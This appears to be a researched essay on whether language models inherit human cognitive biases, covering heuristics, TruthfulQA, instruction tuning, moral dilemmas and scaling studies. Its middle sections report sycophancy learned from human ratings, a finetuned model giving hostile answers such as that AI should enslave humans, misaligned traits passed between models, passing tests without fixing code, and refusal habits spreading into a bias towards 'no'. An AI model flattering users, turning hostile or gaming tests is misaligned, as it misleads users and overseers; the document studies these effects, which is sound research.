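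*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) criticizes *Homo heuristicus* as a description of people, disputing the evidence that most people use these heuristics. Even if that criticism is right, it doesn't affect the comparisons of how well the heuristics predict.

Ignoring cues is only one way to avoid fitting noise. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention ridge regression, which can use every cue but shrinks the weights towards zero. This adds some statistical bias in return for a larger reduction in variance. A capable AI could similarly avoid fitting noise without discarding most of its information.

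### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner has to prefer some generalisations over others, whatever method it uses. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) credits Mitchell with proving in 1980 that a learner without any inductive bias can't do better than memorisation. Suppose mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds, and the learner has to work out which kinds are poisonous. There are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Once the learner knows whether six of the kinds are poisonous, four rules still fit. Each of the two remaining kinds is poisonous under two of these rules and safe under the other two, so a learner with no preference among the rules can only guess.

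Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem likewise shows that no inductive bias is best for every possible problem. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner is right equally often on cases it has not seen. A learner who expects similar mushrooms to be alike will do well under some of the four remaining rules and badly under others, and will have the same average as a learner who expects the opposite.

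Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that, because it is hard to learn from little data, minds do better with a toolbox of specialised heuristics than with a single general-purpose method. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues are more optimistic about general methods. They argue that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit this structure well.

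They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. Fewer than one in 1,000 binary strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Wolpert's average is therefore mostly over problems without any pattern, which are extremely uncommon in practice. For data with simple structure, a general preference for simple explanations is enough.

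*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* recommends a soft preference for simple solutions, so that the learner can still adopt a complicated one if no simple one fits the data. If this works as well as its defenders hope, a capable AI may not need a separate shortcut for each kind of problem.

The need for inductive bias is thus a weak reason to expect human-like errors. A learner that prefers simple rules will sometimes be wrong, for example if it sees 2, 4, 8 and predicts 16 when the next number is 14. But the theorems don't require it to move its estimates towards an irrelevant number.

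### Better heuristics in chess

A chess program can't search to the end of most games, so it has to estimate how good the positions it reaches are. Stockfish, one of the top programs, traditionally relied on handwritten rules for this estimate and a very fast search. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and used a neural network to evaluate positions and guide its search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists AlphaZero's speed as 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish's as 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, according to *Learning to Play*. It judged fewer positions but judged them better, though it did not necessarily use less computation, since a large neural network needs far more for each position than handwritten rules do.

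More search doesn't always make up for a poor evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles, was losing to Stockfish but set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position at +7, when +3 already corresponds to a more than 99 per cent chance of winning. It kept overestimating its chances as it searched further, with its score staying above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw.

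DeepMind researchers went further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) and left out explicit search during play. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish would rate each legal move. The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level without search.

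These networks got their skill from earlier computation. Stockfish would have needed about 24 years on a single processor to produce the ratings that DeepMind's network learned from. The network condensed those ratings into a heuristic it could apply quickly, much as a grandmaster's intuition draws on years of study. A system that answers at once may therefore depend on extensive earlier calculation and may have inherited its mistakes.

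Even so, search has remained useful. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17 the strongest chess engine of its time. It combines Stockfish's traditional search with an improved heuristic, a neural network that helps evaluate positions.

Good heuristics are unusually easy to learn in chess because the rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and a program can play itself millions of times. An AI that makes one-off estimates about companies or wars gets much less feedback, so its heuristics could stay poor for longer.

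### Simple rules for dealing with others

A finite reasoner may also do better with a simple rule when it deals with other agents. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, and they play ten rounds. Two players who reason backwards see no reason to cooperate in the last round, then none in the round before, and so on, so they defect throughout and get 10 points each. Two players who use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's previous move, get 30 points each.

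A player using tit-for-tat retaliates automatically, without working out whether retaliation will benefit the player. A capable AI might use a rule like this because it takes little computation and tends to work, and the AI wouldn't need any desire to see the other player suffer. But a more calculating opponent can exploit the rule. In a ten-round game, the opponent can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when there is no later round for retaliation.

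## The view that trained models inherit biases from their data

Limited computation forces every reasoner to use heuristics, but it doesn't determine which ones. A language model gets most of its heuristics from text that people wrote, which contains their mistakes along with their knowledge. If models inherit biases this way, a more capable model might make some mistakes more often, because it is better at predicting what people write.

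### Why a better predictor can be a better imitator of error

If a shop cuts the price of a $100 coat by 50 per cent and later raises the new price by 50 per cent, the coat costs $75, though it is tempting to say $100. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who write about this puzzle say $100, the other 30 per cent say $75, and a language model learns from what they wrote.

During pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives the wrong answer a probability of q and the right answer the rest, its average penalty on this puzzle is

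L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q = 0.7. A model that gave the wrong answer a probability of only 0.1 would be right far more often than the writers, but its penalty would be about 1.64. Further training would push that probability back towards 0.7.

A perfect predictor's error rate depends on how the software turns its probabilities into text. If the software samples from those probabilities, the answer is wrong 70 per cent of the time. If it always picks the most likely answer, it is wrong every time, even though 30 per cent of the writers got the puzzle right.

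A much weaker model might not make this mistake. If it has barely learned to follow questions about prices, it may answer $50 or $200 as readily as $100. It will nearly always be wrong, but it won't favor the intuitive answer until it has learned what people usually say.

People also write textbooks, corrections and books about cognitive bias, and a good predictor has to learn to predict these too. Suppose three quarters of the discussions of the puzzle are forum posts, which are wrong 90 per cent of the time, and one quarter are maths lessons, which are wrong 10 per cent of the time. That gives the same 70 per cent overall. A predictor that can't tell forum posts from lessons will give the wrong answer a probability of 70 per cent in both. A better one will give it 90 per cent after text that looks like a forum post and 10 per cent after text that looks like a lesson. Because lessons use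 many different prices and percentages, learning the arithmetic would also improve the better predictor's predictions.

So pretraining can teach a model both to make the mistake and to avoid it, and the context determines which it does. This only helps with errors that some group of writers reliably avoids. Tversky and Kahneman found that even people with extensive statistical training make intuitive errors in intricate problems, so there may be little text in which anyone gets those problems right.

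Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that some biases are present in the statistics of ordinary language, such as which words tend to occur together. For example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, though the two rates are equivalent. A model could pick up this preference from the words that tend to appear near "survival" and "mortality", without reading about anyone who chose badly. Removing every wrong answer from the training data would leave such patterns in place.

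A model that has read warnings about biases may still show them. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models prompts meant to reduce their biases. The prompts made the models much less likely to favour an option because of its place in a list. But accuracy fell by 4.4 per cent on a group of judgement biases that includes anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy.

### Popular falsehoods

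In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans present the classic evidence that better prediction can make answers worse. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a superstition or misconception. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text, and they contrast such answers with errors that come from learning too little. For example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered that 1241 times 123 is 14,812, when the product is 152,643. A model that predicts text better should make fewer errors like this one but repeat popular falsehoods more often.

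Larger models of the time were mostly less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror." The largest version predicted seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model Lin and colleagues tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

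The benchmark counts "No comment" as truthful, so a small model can score well by saying nothing useful. This can't fully explain why larger models scored worse, because they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models couldn't evade the question. The choice of questions could also have exaggerated the trend, because Lin and colleagues chose 437 of them after discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used to select the questions, showed a similar trend. And when the researchers changed one to three words in the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.

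Lin and colleagues expected further training with a goal other than imitation to improve answers more than size alone would. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports this. Before post-training, GPT-4 did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5, but training on human feedback then improved its performance substantially. However, the questions and their answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may do well partly because it was trained on them.

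### What instruction tuning adds

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models with versions that had further training on instructions and, in one case, on human ratings. The biases were mostly stronger after the further training. If they came only from imitating text, they should have been strongest just after pretraining.

One of their tests measured the certainty effect. People often prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The second choice only multiplies both probabilities by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose the $4,000 gamble both times or neither time. The researchers scored a model by how much more often it chose the $3,000 option when that option was certain.

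They also tested for belief bias. One score measures how much more often a model rejects an invalid argument when its conclusion is unbelievable than when the argument is about invented things such as "zint". Both scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as humans.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.04 |
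| GPT-3.5, trained on instructions | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human ratings | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on instructions | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| T5, trained on instructions | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The increases were statistically significant except for the certainty effect in T5. OpenAI did not publish the details of the GPT versions, so they may differ in more than their instruction training. The Mistral and T5 comparisons therefore better isolate the effect of that training.

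A score near zero doesn't show that the pretrained models reasoned well. In a third test, on choices between products, the pretrained GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. A model that can't follow an argument is also unlikely to be misled by how believable the conclusion is. Across the three GPT versions, accuracy on the logic problems rose along with belief bias. Instruction tuning may therefore have made the models competent enough to show a bias they already had.

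GPT-4 did not follow this pattern on the logic problems. It was 84 per cent accurate and showed less belief bias than either GPT-3.5 version. *Instructed to Bias* notes that some of GPT-4's training data was meant to improve mathematical reasoning, but does not establish whether this was the cause. On one version of the product test, however, GPT-4 was more biased than GPT-3.5.

### Swapping the training data

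*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether instruction tuning creates biases or brings out existing ones. It uses two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers finetuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

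If the instruction data create the biases, then models with the same instruction data should have similar scores. If pretraining does, then models with the same pretraining should. The researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a space with one dimension per bias, and measured how well each way of grouping the models separated the points. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for each model is

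s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the models in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score of 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

Grouping the models by pretrained model gave an average score of 0.104. Grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 from random groups. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score, and much of the variation between models came from something else. The same ranking held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on different instruction data.

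These results are compatible with *Instructed to Bias* if instruction tuning brings out tendencies that pretraining has already set. For example, OLMo and T5 both started with scores close to zero on belief bias for valid arguments. After tuning on their original instruction data, T5's score rose to 0.50 and OLMo's fell to −0.32, the opposite of the human direction. When the researchers swapped the data, most versions of each model still had a bias in the same direction.

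Both models learned from text that people wrote, so that alone can't explain why one leans towards the human error while OLMo, with its negative score, leans away from it. The models also differ in architecture, and *Planted in Pretraining* can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the text. It shows that much of a model's pattern of biases is in place before instruction tuning, but it doesn't trace any bias to human errors in the data. Its models are also small by current standards, and the swapped training used example responses, without the long reinforcement learning that recent assistants undergo.

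### A bias stronger than the human one

Imitation alone would not explain a model that is more biased than people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on realistic moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act.

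Most models were also biased towards answering "no" however the question was worded, which people barely were. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, Cheung and colleagues asked about both doing something and not doing it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

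Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, nor did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments to predict people's choices. The comparison included only one pretrained model, so another might have reacted differently to the same chatbot training.

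Models may favour "no" because chatbot training teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and the habit of refusing could spread to questions where "no" isn't the cautious answer. For example, a model that favours "no" gives worse advice to someone who asks whether to stop a friend from doing something dangerous.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference about the outcome. In one scenario, a friend could kill an injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" both times means the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, so no view about the deer can justify both answers.

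All eight models that Lee and colleagues tested gave this pair of answers in some scenarios, though the larger model in a family did so less often. On average, the models did it in about 30 per cent of the scenarios chosen because ethical theories disagree on them, and in about 17 per cent of a random selection. Prompts that asked a model to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes made the model more likely to say "yes" to both questions, which is just as inconsistent.

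### How ratings reward agreement

Post-training on human ratings can also teach sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. A common method begins by asking raters which of two responses they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score r so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

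Suppose a user states a mistaken view and raters prefer the response that agrees with it 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because some share the mistake and others do not check. The agreeing response then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the response that corrects the user.

The developers next train the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. An assistant that used to agree with such users half the time would then agree about 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of the raters' choices favoured the correction. Picking the likeliest answer to the coat puzzle similarly turns a modest majority among people into near-uniform behaviour in the model.

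Huang and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues as showing that sycophancy emerges from training on human feedback. The study found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

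Better raters would help with claims they can verify. Training also rewards agreement with the user less if raters see the correct answer beside the response, or if developers add examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. On questions of taste or politics, raters may have nothing to verify and can mistake agreement for good judgement.

### How narrow training spreads

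Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in general, so training on a few examples to correct an inherited bias could have wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

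A control experiment suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the hostility. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the assistant's code was just as flawed, but the resulting model did not become hostile. The model seems to have also learned from the assistant's reason for writing the code.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training on other narrow data, such as bad medical advice. The effect appeared in up to 40 per cent of answers, and even in a model with half a billion parameters. Still, most answers in these experiments were not hostile, and the rates depend heavily on the questions and the model. The experiments also concern malice, so it is a guess that training a model to anchor in one kind of task would make it more prone to other cognitive biases.

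*The persona selection model* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposes that a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters to predict human text. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Training on examples of secretly sabotaged customer code makes a malicious character more likely, because someone who does this is probably malicious in other ways. Flawed code written for a class doesn't suggest malice in the same way, because the person writing it is probably a teacher.

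If this account is right, models inherit habits from human text and also learn which habits go together. This could reduce cognitive biases. In the coat example, an assistant whose character resembles a careful maths teacher would give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time instead of 70. But it would also make the errors that careful teachers make, and a model could also take on a character who gets angry when people mistreat it. Anthropic leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains and whether it will remain accurate as post-training becomes more extensive.

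Models can also inherit traits from other models. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used the sequences to train a second copy of the original model. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Training a copy on numbers from a misaligned model likewise made some of the copy's answers harmful.

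The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting parameters. Cloud and colleagues prove that when the models do share them, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second model away from the first, whatever the outputs are about. This suggests that the numbers contain no information about owls that an unrelated model could use. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) reproduced the effect but found it fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. If cognitive biases spread in the same way, a developer who trains a new model on the answers of an older model with the same starting parameters could pass on a bias even after removing every biased answer. Nobody has shown this for a bias like anchoring.

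### When software can check the answer

The main objection to the inheritance view is that developers no longer rely only on imitation and ratings. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets a model try a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. In the coat puzzle, only $75 earns a reward, even though 70 per cent of writers said $100. With enough such training, the model should stop giving the popular answer.

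The objection is strong in mathematics and programming. Lin and colleagues note that models trained on public code learned to write buggy code because programmers do. Software tests can catch many of these bugs, so training can now penalise them directly. This doesn't penalise bugs the tests miss, and a model may learn to pass the tests without fixing the underlying problem, but training no longer rewards it for copying a bug that makes the tests fail.

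This kind of training also works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer. If it gives the correct answer of $75 in 30 per cent of its attempts, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^8). If the model avoids an inherited error only once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts will include a correct answer less than 1 per cent of the time, and there will rarely be anything to reward. Reinforcement learning therefore removes an error more easily when some writers avoid it than when almost everyone makes it.

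Forecasts and business estimates are harder to check. A company can eventually compare its estimate of next year's sales with the real figure, but that figure comes late and depends partly on luck. A model could learn from thousands of resolved forecasts that irrelevant anchors make its estimates worse, but it can't learn this from questions that are never resolved, such as what a cancelled project would have earned.

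Training can change how models answer moral questions, even though these questions have no answer key. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two classic dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, 1,000 times each. Asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and o1-mini 99.2 per cent. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never said yes, and o1-mini said yes 40.1 per cent of the time. The models differ in more than their reasoning, so the cause is unclear. No test can establish that o1-mini's answers are better, because people disagree about whether to push the man.

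Dentella and colleagues conclude that correcting a bias in such cases means choosing which values the model should have. A self-driving car that never swerves will hit three pedestrians when it could have hit one, and a programmer who changes this takes a moral position. Consistency is easier to test. Software can detect that a model answered "no" to both questions about the deer, and developers could reward the model for consistent answers. But a model that always lets the deer die would earn the same reward as one that always lets it live, so the model's choice would still depend on its earlier training and on what raters liked.

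## Whether biases shrink as models grow

The view that capability removes biases predicts lower bias scores in larger or newer models, while the inheritance view allows some scores to rise. Since 2022, researchers have found examples of both falling and rising scores.

### Early results

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 on 12 short problems from psychology experiments. It solved six, and all 12 of its answers were ones a person might give. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but GPT-3 gave 10 cents, the first answer most people think of. Small changes in wording could also make it fail problems it had solved.

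In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found belief bias in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Like people, Chinchilla accepted invalid arguments more often when their conclusions were believable. An example of such an argument is that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since many things that need water are not flowers.

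Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) compared models of different sizes on new puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind. The smallest GPT models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger ones increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, and ChatGPT then gave mostly correct ones. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was right more than 90 per cent of the time. The tempting wrong answer, which people also tend to give, therefore became more common as models grew more capable, and then less common.

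The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition launched in 2022, offered money for tasks that show inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models get larger or compute more. One of the 11 winning tasks, hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was a good decision. For example, a man has a 91 per cent chance of losing $900 and a 9 per cent chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and wins. On average the bet loses about $819, so taking it was a bad decision even though he won. The prompt began with solved examples in which every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. Larger models were more likely to learn the wrong rule from these examples and judge the bet by its outcome.

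*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) tested the tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as the largest model in the competition. Performance kept getting worse as models grew on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others it fell and then recovered. GPT-4 later got nearly every hindsight-neglect question right, according to OpenAI's technical report. A bias that grows with size in one study may therefore shrink in larger models, so a trend in small models is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

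### When the remaining errors look more human

A model can make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them are the kind people typically make. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 15 of those errors are human-like. A stronger model gets 20 wrong, and 12 of those are human-like. The human-like share has risen from 25 to 60 per cent, even though human-like errors fell from 15 to 12 and other errors fell from 45 to 8.

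In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) found a less reassuring pattern in OpenAI's models. They tested the models on 61 reasoning and decision-making problems for which a psychological theory, the erotetic (question-based) theory of reason, predicts people's answers. One problem states that a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It then states that the hand contains an ace. Most people conclude that the hand contains a queen, but it could consist of a king, a jack and an ace.

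According to the theory, people make this mistake because they treat the first statement as a question about which of the two hands it is, and the ace as the answer. The same procedure often works. For example, if someone learns that a hand with an ace also has a king, and then that the hand has an ace, the procedure correctly yields a king. On this account, a language model could learn the fallacy from text that contains only sound everyday reasoning.

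The researchers asked each model either what follows from the premises or whether a particular conclusion follows.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a correct conclusion | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Produced a human-like fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Endorsed a correct conclusion | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Endorsed a human-like fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |

These percentages mean that, when the models had to produce a conclusion, GPT-3 gave 27 wrong answers, including 11 human-like fallacies, and GPT-4 gave 22, including 21 human-like fallacies. This assumes that no answer counted as both correct and fallacious. The slight fall in total errors could easily be chance. The near doubling of human-like fallacies is harder to dismiss, because a difference that large would arise only about 1 per cent of the time if both models were equally prone to them.

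GPT-4 did much better when it only had to judge a proposed conclusion. It endorsed many more correct answers than GPT-3 and hardly any more fallacies. It could apparently recognise some fallacies that it would still commit when drawing its own conclusions.

Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, extended the test to 38 models from many developers. They used software based on the same theory to generate 383 problems that should lead people into a fallacy, then set them in unfamiliar stories. In one, an alchemist reports that either cosmic dust can transmute things and vital mercury can bend time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits.

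Their proxy for capability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For each model, they calculated

share = human-like fallacies / all logically incorrect answers

The share tended to be higher in models with higher ratings, but the relationship was moderate and had many exceptions. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

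Correctness did not rise with the rating; the correlation between them was −0.04. The models were right 40.6 per cent of the time on average. Three quarters of them got less than 45 per cent right, though the best got 91.7 per cent. The first version's abstract begins with the claim that overall reasoning capability increases as models become more sophisticated. This must refer to performance on other tasks, because the same abstract reports no such increase on these problems.

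The first version also describes the result as inverse scaling and claims that more capable models are significantly more likely to commit human-like errors. A later version adds that the absolute rate of fallacies did not rise detectably with the rating, and describes the finding as a change in the composition of errors. The published paper has a more cautious title, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2026). The data support only the narrower claim. If models make as many errors as before and a larger share are fallacies, the number of fallacies should rise, so the failure to detect a rise suggests that the effect is small.

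The measure of correctness is also generous. An answer counted as correct if it followed logically from the premises, so repeating a premise counted. A cautious model that only repeated what the alchemist said would have scored well, which may partly explain why correctness did not track capability.

The order of the premises makes no difference in logic, but people commit fewer of these fallacies when the premises are reversed. Order also affected GPT-4.5, one of the highest-rated models in the study. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, it gave a logically correct answer to 68 per cent of the problems on which it had committed a fallacy. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figure was 20 per cent.

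### Beliefs and preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that biases in beliefs (what a reasoner takes to be true) and biases in preferences (what it chooses) moved in opposite directions as models advanced. The study tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, comparing a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Each model answered ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences, 100 times each.

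One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. A person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a 50 per cent chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In a second scenario, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. In both scenarios, the choice is between a certain total of $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. No one who cares only about how much money they end up with would switch.

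Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational if the model took the certain option both times, and as human-like if it switched the way people do. A model that gambled both times went into a third category, "other", although it would have been just as consistent. Their standard for rational preferences therefore includes some aversion to risk as well as consistency.

Their clearest belief task is a forecasting exercise. A series of numbers follows the rule

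x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

where ε_t is a random shock and ρ determines how much of each value carries over to the next. Suppose μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50. The best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to expect more of the latest value to last, and someone who acts as if ρ were 0.6 would forecast 30. This mistake has a right answer to compare it with, which the choice between gambles lacks.

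The researchers generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ. They showed the models a chart of the first 40 values, asked for forecasts over five rounds, and calculated the ρ that the forecasts implied. Only six models took part because the Llama models and the older models could not read charts. When GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast one step ahead, their forecasts implied a ρ close to the true value. Their smaller counterparts overestimated ρ, as people do, most of all when the true value was low.

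The psychology questions showed the same split. The table gives two of the examples that Bini and colleagues highlight, with the number of questions on which a model mostly gave the kind of answer described.

| | Older model | Recent, smaller | Recent, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: human-like answers to the 6 preference questions | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini: rational answers to the 10 belief questions | 2 | 5 | 10 |

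Other families improved less. Llama 3 70B, the largest recent Llama in the study, answered only five of the ten belief questions rationally. Across all four families, larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers about preferences than smaller ones. They also gave more human-like answers, but that increase was not statistically significant, whereas the increase from older to newer models was.

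The improvement in beliefs did not extend to forecasts five steps ahead, where the large models again made the human mistake of overestimating persistence. With ρ at 0.6, less than 8 per cent of today's value should remain after five steps, but a forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.8 expects 33 per cent to remain. When the researchers told the models what kind of process had generated the series, even the one-step forecasts became more biased. The same information did not affect human forecasters in the original experiment.

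"Larger" is also a doubtful label for some of these models. The study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o is newer, and a later version of it scored 1408 in the Arena ratings that Richardson and colleagues used, compared with 1163 for GPT-4. By that measure, the more capable model in this pair made the more biased forecasts.

To explain the split, Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computation may help models find the statistically correct answers to belief questions, while training on human ratings may pull their preferences towards human ones. The second conjecture fits the earlier finding that the certainty effect, a bias in choices between gambles, was strongest in the GPT version trained on human ratings.

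### Do larger models imitate people better?

Another possible reason for human-like preferences is that larger models predict people better. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) tested this kind of prediction in 85 models, which all used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and were trained on web text from the same source. The models had between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. Comparing them isolates the effect of scale much better than comparing commercial models does.

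One of the tests used Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. The model reads what a participant has done so far and assigns probabilities to the participant's next choice. To score well, it has to predict bad choices as well as good ones. The prediction error, or loss, followed a simple rule:

log(loss) ≈ α + β log(compute)

Here β is negative, so each tenfold increase in training computation reduces the loss by the same proportion. Training computation explained 97 per cent of the variation in loss across the models on this test. This supports the inheritance view's assumption that better pretrained models are also better at predicting what people do, including their mistakes.

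Attitudes to risk were among the exceptions. Ziems and colleagues also examined 35 larger pretrained models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see whether lower loss went with more accurate predictions. They do not expect scale alone to bring much improvement in at least a third of the experiments, including a study of risky choices. They then trained models from two families further on the transcripts. The largest of these models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, still did not significantly outperform the smallest in the risky-choice study.

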